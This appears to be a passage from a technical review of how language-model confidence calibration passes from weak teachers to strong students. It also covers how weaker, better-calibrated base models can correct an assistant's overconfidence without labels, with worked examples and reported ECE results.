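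How closely a student copies its teacher also depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers trained on a larger model's internal representation of science questions. The teachers could use only some of the features in this representation, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any teacher exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than its teachers, and it agreed with them much more often than they were right. When the researchers replaced the teachers' errors with random ones, keeping label accuracy the same, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When they combined the two kinds of error, the student removed the random errors but kept the teachers' predictable ones.

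The random and predictable errors correspond to the two cases in the spam example. The experiment used hard labels, so in theory the student should be underconfident after training on random errors and overconfident after training on predictable ones. The accuracy and agreement results support the first step of that argument, but the experiment did not test the prediction about confidence.

### A loss that rewards the student for trusting itself

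Burns and colleagues also changed the training loss so that a student could more easily disagree with its teacher. Their auxiliary confidence loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f}_t),$$

where CE is the log loss of the student's probabilities $f$ against a target. One target is the teacher's soft label, $f_w$. The other, $\hat{f}_t$, is the student's own prediction hardened to 0 or 1, depending on whether the student's probability is above a threshold $t$. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

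The threshold changes from batch to batch so that exactly half the examples get a hardened label of 1. This suits the experiment's tasks, where both labels were about equally common, but it forces errors in any batch that isn't evenly split. If 20 of 32 examples truly have label 1, at least four of them get the wrong hardened label.

The loss is the same as ordinary log loss against a mixture of the two targets. For a given example, it is therefore lowest when the student's probability for label 1 is

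$$p^* = (1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat{f}_t.$$

This makes it possible to work out what the loss does to confidence. Suppose the student's hardened answer stays the same during training.

| Teacher's probability for the student's answer | Student's target, $\alpha = 0$ | Student's target, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Student's target, $\alpha = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
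| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In the bottom row, the teacher gives the other label a probability of 0.8, so ordinary training pushes the student to switch to that label. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the student instead keeps its answer, and its confidence moves towards 0.80. The target for the student's own answer is never below $\alpha$, however low a probability the teacher gives that answer.

Whether this improves calibration depends on how often the student is right. The student in the previous section always gives the correct answer but learned a confidence of only 0.68 from its teacher's soft labels. The confidence loss would raise this to 0.84 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and to 0.92 with $\alpha = 0.75$, cutting its ECE from 0.32 to 0.16 and 0.08 respectively. But the second term of the loss doesn't depend on whether the student's answer is correct, so a student whose hardened answers are right only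 60% of the time would also move towards an average confidence of at least 0.75, and would be overconfident by at least 0.15.

These figures apply to a student that reaches the minimum of the loss. Real students train for a limited time, and $\alpha$ is below its maximum for part of that time, so the effect on their confidence may be smaller.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the loss raised the median share of the accuracy gap recovered on the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It reduced the student's agreement with the teacher mainly where the teacher was wrong. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method therefore seems to work best for students whose own answers are much better than their teacher's, and their extra confidence is also the most likely to be justified.

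Burns and colleagues judge their students by accuracy and agreement with the teacher, neither of which measures calibration. They describe the labels from the teachers, small models trained on true labels, as "typically well-calibrated". That description does not extend to the students, particularly after training with a loss that rewards higher confidence.

### Deciding which weak labels to trust

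If a teacher's labels are well calibrated, one could train the student only on those the teacher is most confident about. Burns and colleagues tried this with the top 5% to 20% of examples for each label. It helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%, probably because the selected examples were also the easiest. In other experiments with true labels and a fixed number of examples, models trained only on easy examples usually did worse than models trained on a wider range. Researchers can therefore use good calibration to find labels that are likely to be right, but they need another way to find the examples the student would learn most from.

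*Trust Functions* (2026) trains small networks on a model's internal activations to predict which weak labels are correct. It aims to select labels more reliably than rules based on the model's output. The paper also cites earlier work in which confidently wrong labels destabilized the student's training when the data had shifted. The teacher's overconfidence does the most harm in such cases, because a rule based on its confidence would keep those wrong labels.

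In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student learns to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(IK), for "I know". Depending on this estimate, the student trains on either its own label or the teacher's. The method first smooths the teacher's labels using the labels of related questions.

This is like setting $\alpha$ in the confidence loss to 1 on questions where the student's P(IK) is high and to 0 on the rest. Training the student on its own hard labels pushes it towards complete certainty, so if 85% of the answers kept for training are right, its confidence in them could end up as much as 0.15 too high. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Llama 3 on questions it could already answer. A well-calibrated P(IK) limits how many wrong answers enter the training set, but it does not by itself keep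 the student calibrated afterwards.

Li and Cai (2026) argue in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a teacher's own errors are a poor guide for choosing among teachers, because the student is affected only by the part of those errors that it learns. They prove this for squared error and students that learn linearly, such as a linear classifier on top of a frozen network. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the teachers' largest errors are of a kind the student can represent.

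For yes/no questions, this squared error is the part of the Brier score that a better model could remove, so it includes both miscalibration and failure to tell cases apart. The result therefore suggests that a teacher's ECE may also be a poor guide to what its student inherits, although Li and Cai do not derive a result for ECE. They also construct two scenarios with identical unlabelled observations, where training on a given teacher's labels reduces the error in one scenario and increases it in the other. No method can tell the two scenarios apart without some correct labels. A few correct labels can be enough to choose between teachers, and the number needed depends on what remains unknown about the teachers, not on the size of the student's representation.

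### Distillation, where the teacher is larger

There is much more evidence on knowledge distillation, which usually trains a small student to match the probabilities of a large teacher. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, trained two kinds of small image classifier on CIFAR-100 with 17 teachers. They measured each teacher's adaptive calibration error, which resembles ECE but puts an equal number of predictions in each bin and checks the probability of every label. Students of better-calibrated teachers were more accurate. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in student accuracy explained by a linear fit to each property.

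| Student | Teacher's calibration error | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-2 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The 17 teachers also differ in design, so a correlation cannot establish that calibration is the cause. Kim and colleagues therefore applied temperature scaling to the teachers. This raised the students' accuracy in all six pairs of teacher and student with similar designs, but only by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. Much of this gain could come from softer labels in general. Testing temperatures above the one that gives the best calibration would help show whether students benefit from calibration or just from softer labels.

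In *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, Yang and Song (2021) found that larger teachers could be too overconfident for a student to imitate well. After they calibrated the teachers, larger ones produced better students.

These results concern the student's accuracy. The evidence on calibration suggests that students do not simply inherit their teachers' calibration. Mishra (2023), in *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, obtained calibrated students from uncalibrated teachers on four image datasets by adding data augmentation, such as blending two training images, without making the students less accurate. A well-calibrated teacher can also produce a poorly calibrated student. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, compares reliability diagrams for a large teacher and its small student, and concludes that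 distillation transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

Distillation differs from weak-to-strong training in a way that changes what an overconfident teacher does. The students of Kim and colleagues trained on the correct labels as well as the teacher's probabilities:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\text{CE}(q, y) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $p$ the teacher's probabilities, $q$ the student's, and $\lambda$ the weight on the teacher. They describe an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of calibrated probabilities and the correct label, with shares $1-k$ and $k$. Its overconfidence then simply gives more weight to the correct label. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 0.4, the calibrated part gets a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the student learns less from the teacher but nothing false.

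An overconfident weak teacher puts too much probability on its own answer, which is often wrong, and the student has no correct labels to compensate. Overconfidence should therefore do more harm in weak-to-strong training than in distillation. A strong pretrained student also has knowledge that its teacher lacks, so its disagreements with the teacher are more likely to be improvements. A small student in distillation may disagree because it has too little capacity to match its teacher, so its disagreements are more likely to be mistakes.

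Soft labels transmit confidence in the same way in both settings, since both kinds of student train to match the teacher's probabilities. In weak-to-strong experiments, researchers can also soften an overconfident teacher's probabilities before it labels the data, using some correct labels held back from the teacher's training. This would change the student's labels without changing the teacher's answers, so it would cleanly test whether the teacher's calibration affects the student's.

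### Students that act over many steps

Developers also distil large agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, into smaller ones. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) conclude that whether calibration transfers to the smaller agents "remains largely untested". They found no paper in their collection that measures how well confidence in completing a whole task is calibrated when the student chooses the steps.

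Some methods estimate an agent's chance of success from what it has done so far. If such a method is calibrated for the teacher, the calibration-transfer gap is the largest miscalibration that can appear when it is applied to the student. For example, if the teacher recovers from a certain kind of error 80% of the time and the student only 50% of the time, an estimate of 0.8 is right for the teacher but 0.3 too high for the student. The student's early mistakes can also lead it into situations that the teacher rarely meets, where the estimate may be unreliable for both.

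Lin and colleagues note that training the student on sequences of steps it produced itself is one remedy for unfamiliar situations. It is unknown whether this also narrows the calibration gap. With a strong student and a weak teacher, the difference in ability would have the opposite effect. The student would recover more often than its teacher, so an estimate calibrated for the teacher would be too low for the student.

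## Using a weaker, better-calibrated model to correct a stronger one

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker but better-calibrated model, called the reference, to adjust a strong model's output probabilities without retraining it. The method runs both models on unlabelled questions and changes the strong model's probabilities where they contradict the reference's. This avoids training on a weak teacher's labels, which can pass on the teacher's mistakes. In the experiments, the reference is a base model and the strong model is the assistant built from it, since post-training tends to raise accuracy but harm calibration.

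### Forecasts that contradict each other

In an example from the paper, a strong model and a weaker reference model forecast whether investments will double in value. The strong model gives a 10% chance for half of the investments (group A) and 70% for the rest (group B), which averages 40%. The reference model gives 50% for every investment. If the reference model is calibrated, half of the investments double, so the strong model's forecasts for the two groups cannot both be right.

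Let $a$ and $b$ be the true shares that double in groups A and B. The groups are equally large, so a calibrated reference implies that $a + b = 1$. The correction replaces the strong model's forecasts with the nearest pair that sums to 1. This adds 10 percentage points to each forecast, giving 20% and 80%.

To see what this gains, take a group in which a share $a$ doubles. The expected squared error of a forecast $p$ is

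$$a(1-p)^2 + (1-a)p^2 = p^2 - 2ap + a.$$

Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 in group A lowers this by $0.2a - 0.03$, and moving from 0.7 to 0.8 in group B lowers it by $0.2b - 0.15$. The average reduction is

$$\frac{0.2(a+b) - 0.18}{2} = \frac{0.2 - 0.18}{2} = 0.01,$$

whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, as long as they add up to 1.

| Share doubling in A | Share doubling in B | Squared error before | Squared error after |
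|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The guarantee covers the average squared error, but not the error within each group. If 10% of group A doubles, the original forecast for that group is exactly right and the correction makes it worse, though it improves the forecast for group B by more. The guarantee also doesn't cover ECE. In this example, ECE falls only if between 10% and 30% of group A doubles, and otherwise stays the same.

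### When a guaranteed improvement exists

Two models are mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. Kong and colleagues prove that a correction guaranteed to reduce expected loss exists exactly when the models are not mutually calibrated. The loss can be squared error, log loss (if no forecast is exactly 0 or 1) or another loss that rewards honest probabilities.

When the models are mutually calibrated, there is no guarantee that a correction will reduce the strong model's expected loss. Without the true answers, nobody can rule out the pattern of outcomes that makes both models calibrated. Under that pattern, the strong model's forecasts already equal the true frequencies, so any change would increase its expected loss.

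When mutual calibration fails, moving the strong model's forecasts to the nearest point of a convex region improves them. The region contains every set of possible outcome frequencies for those forecasts that is consistent with the reference being calibrated. In the example, it is the line $a + b = 1$. The move brings the forecasts closer to every point in the region, including the true frequencies. For squared error, the guaranteed gain is the average squared distance moved, here $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and no other correction can guarantee more.

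Two forecasters are mutually calibrated exactly when nobody can make a riskless profit by trading between them, a condition economists call the absence of arbitrage. Suppose two people hold these forecasts and trade at prices they consider fair. A trader could buy tickets from the first person at an average price of 0.40, each paying 1 if an investment doubles, and sell them to the second for 0.50. The trader would gain an average of 0.10 per ticket, whichever investments double.

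A reference model that always forecasts 50% can fail to correct a strong model that is badly overconfident. Suppose the strong model forecasts 10% for half the cases and 90% for the other half, and the events actually happen 40% and 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.30, but its average forecast is 50%, the same as the reference's, so the method changes nothing. A reference whose forecasts vary from case to case is more useful, because the outcomes have to match each of its forecasts separately. Two references with an ECE of 0 can therefore differ greatly in how much they can correct.

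The method also depends on knowing which model to trust, since a contradiction does not reveal which one is wrong. If the true overall share in the example is $r$ instead of 50%, the correction lowers the squared error by $0.2r - 0.09$. It still helps if $r$ is above 45%, but if the strong model's average of 40% was right, it raises the error by 0.01. For an imperfect reference, Kong and colleagues prove that the improvement is at least

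$$G - K\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $G$ is the gain guaranteed with a perfect reference, $K$ grows with the size of the correction, and $\varepsilon$ is the reference's calibration error summed over the labels. This bound is very cautious. In the example it promises an improvement only if the reference is within 0.25 percentage points of the true share, although the direct calculation shows that an overestimate of almost 5 points does no harm.

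### Correcting 8B assistants with their base models

Kong and colleagues tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3. Each model outputs an answer letter, and the letter's token probability is taken as the model's confidence. The loss is the negative of Damani and colleagues' reward, so it penalizes both wrong answers and inaccurate confidence.

Both models answer the same unlabelled questions. The researchers round each confidence to the nearest 0.01, count how often each combination of reports occurs, and solve for the smallest change that removes the contradictions. The result is a lookup table that might, for instance, turn "B with confidence 0.97" into "B with confidence 0.88". Only the assistant has to run on new questions. The table can change an answer as well as a confidence, but accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on the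 two tests below.

MMLU-Redux is a version of MMLU that human reviewers cleaned of faulty questions. Temperature scaling, unlike the correction, used the true answers to the calibration questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant | ECE, corrected | ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 77.2% | 82.5% | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
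| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 65.4% | 70.9% | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 75.7% | 80.3% | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 83.2% | 82.8% | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 71.3% | 78.3% | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 69.9% | 75.4% | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

The correction lowered ECE in all six cases, and in three of them it reduced it more than temperature scaling did. On the full MMLU test, temperature scaling gave the lower ECE for all three models.

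Qwen3's calibration error of 0.035 depends partly on the binning. It was computed with ten bins of equal width. Other numbers and types of bins give errors between 0.057 and 0.071, while the uncorrected assistant stays at 0.127. Rounding the confidences to the nearest 0.005 instead of 0.01 also raises the corrected error, to 0.068. SmoothECE, which uses no bins, is 0.151 for the uncorrected assistant, 0.045 after temperature scaling and 0.041 after the correction. The correction clearly helped Qwen3, but it is much less clear that it beat temperature scaling.

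Llama 3.1 still had the highest ECE, although its base model had the lowest ECE of the three on both tests. Kong and colleagues note that this base model gave an unusually large share of low-confidence answers, which made it a less informative reference. They also tried an uninformative reference, shuffling the answer options and giving each the same probability, which is calibrated by construction. On MMLU-Redux this lowered ECE only from 0.127 to 0.115 for Qwen3 and from 0.253 to 0.245 for Llama, so most of the improvement depends on the information the base model provides about each question.

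Averaging the assistant's confidence with the base model's, a much simpler method, gave a lower ECE than the correction in five of the six cases, though the difference was negligible for Qwen3 on MMLU-Redux. However, averaging requires running the base model on every new question and comes with no guarantee.

Without labels, users have to assume that the base model is the better calibrated of the two, but a small labelled sample can check this. Fewer than 200 labelled questions were enough on average to confirm it in eight of nine combinations of model and test, and the ninth took 750.

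The reference models were usually less accurate than the assistants, but they were not smaller. The experiment therefore tests whether a base model can correct its post-trained version, not whether a small model can correct a large one. The assistants also reasoned before answering and the base models did not, so post-training may not account for the whole difference in ECE between them.

### Fitting a temperature where the models agree

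An earlier method also uses a base model to correct an assistant without labels. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose the temperature that brings the assistant's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. They use only questions on which both models choose the same answer.

The restriction matters because a base model's confidence is about its own answer. Suppose a base model gives its answer a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. The assistant gives the same answer on 80 questions, and 64 of those answers are right. On the other 20, the base model is right 6 times and the assistant 12 times, and the base model gives the assistant's answers a probability of 0.2. If the assistant, whose accuracy is 76%, is equally confident on every question, the two ways of fitting its confidence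 compare as follows.

| Questions used | Fitted confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.16 too low |
| The 80 with the same answer | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 too low |

Leaving out the disagreements removes most, but not all, of the underconfidence in this example. When a more accurate model gives the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right than the base model's confidence suggests.

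A single disagreement can also push the temperature up without limit. Suppose a question has two options, and the assistant gives A the higher probability while the base model gives A only 0.3. Temperature scaling cannot bring the assistant's confidence in A below 0.5, so the match keeps improving as the temperature rises. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options, but it does not always hold. With four options, the base model's most likely answer may be a close second for the assistant, and then a finite temperature fits better.

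Disagreement between the base model and the assistant can make calibration much worse. Kong and colleagues found that Qwen3's base model had an ECE of 0.031 on MMLU-Redux for its own answers. When they used its probabilities as the confidence in the assistant's answers, ECE was 0.123.

With the restriction, the fitted temperature can work about as well as one fitted with labels. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, it lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant's ECE from 0.198 to 0.035, compared with 0.036 for ordinary temperature scaling. Kong and colleagues compared it with their correction on MMLU-Redux, where it did better for Llama 3.1 (0.045 against 0.134) but worse for Ministral 3 (0.091 against 0.022).

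Fitting the assistant's temperature to the base model failed for Ministral 3 on CommonsenseQA, where ECE only fell from 0.169 to 0.167. The base model was probably underconfident, because averaging its confidence with the overconfident assistant's gave an ECE of 0.023. A temperature fitted to an underconfident reference makes the assistant underconfident too. Kong and colleagues' correction adjusts the assistant only enough to remove the contradictions, which may be why it worked better with the same reference.

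Luo and colleagues also used references that were actually smaller than the models being corrected. They corrected GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two large assistants they accessed over the internet, with three small base models from other developers. The table shows ECE on MedMCQA.

| Reference | Reference's own ECE | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.212 | 0.205 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.071 |
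| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.070 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.044 | 0.070 | 0.067 |

Better-calibrated references gave slightly better results, but even the worst of the three removed more than half of the error. A small model can therefore help calibrate a much larger one from a different family. This does not show that small models are better calibrated, because the references differed from the assistants in post-training as well as size. Using a large base model as the reference for the same assistants would help separate the effects of size and post-training.

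Later methods use more information. *DiCal* (2026) also tries to correct for changes in how the assistant arrives at an answer. It lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant on MMLU to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for the method of Luo and colleagues. *SupportCal* (2026) uses other base models of similar size as well as the assistant's own.

### Open-ended answers

It is easy to tell whether two models agree on a multiple-choice question, but a free-text answer can be worded in many ways, and the number of possible answers is practically unlimited. Kong and colleagues warn that computing their lookup table may be infeasible for open-ended answers, because the table grows with the number of possible reports.

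Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by using P(True), so that two models agree if they give the same verdict on a proposed answer. On TruthfulQA, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model as the reference, this lowered the 32-billion-parameter assistant's ECE from 0.310 to 0.052. With the same reference, the 14-billion-parameter assistant's ECE fell only from 0.472 to 0.254.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) computes confidence from the text of the assistant's reply. The base model reads the reply, and the average probability it gives to the reply's tokens becomes the confidence. The table compares this with the assistant's own average token probability and with temperature scaling that uses true answers.

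| Assistant | Questions | ECE, assistant's own confidence | ECE, base model's confidence | ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.130 |
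| Qwen2.5 7B | SQuAD | 0.601 | 0.322 | 0.097 |

The base model's confidence was always better than the assistant's, but outside TriviaQA it was still far from calibrated. One likely reason is that the confidence score averages token probabilities. Suppose a name has four tokens, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9. The average is 0.75, although the model had only a 16% chance of writing that name. The later tokens are easy to predict once the name has begun, so they raise the average even though the first token was unlikely.

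To avoid running the base model on every reply, Tan and colleagues also train a linear map from the assistant's last internal layer to the base model's. Training the map requires questions but no answers. Its average ECE over five datasets and three assistants was 0.186, compared with 0.164 for running the base model. The map also carried over to new kinds of question better than temperature scaling. When they fitted each method on one dataset and tested it on another, temperature scaling's ECE was on average 0.089 higher than on the dataset it was fitted on, while the linear map's hardly changed. Temperature scaling fits the accuracy on one set of questions, so it becomes miscalibrated when a new set is harder or easier.

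On TriviaQA, the method worked better for larger models.

| Qwen2.5 assistant | ECE, assistant's own confidence | ECE, base model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 |
| 14B | 0.269 | 0.066 |
| 32B | 0.266 | 0.054 |
| 72B | 0.209 | 0.044 |

Tan and colleagues attribute this to better calibration in the larger base models, though higher accuracy could also explain part of it. Each assistant's reference was its own base model, so this comparison doesn't test a small reference on a large assistant either.

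Base models appear to be less useful as references when the assistant reasons at length. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions and found that confidence taken from a base model was poorly calibrated. Instead of using a reference, they sample two answers to each unlabelled question from the reasoning model itself and record whether they match. Over many questions, they measure how often the model repeats an answer given with a certain confidence, and use this rate as the new confidence. As with any measure of agreement, a consistent mistake still gets a high confidence, which a well-calibrated reference might have lowered.
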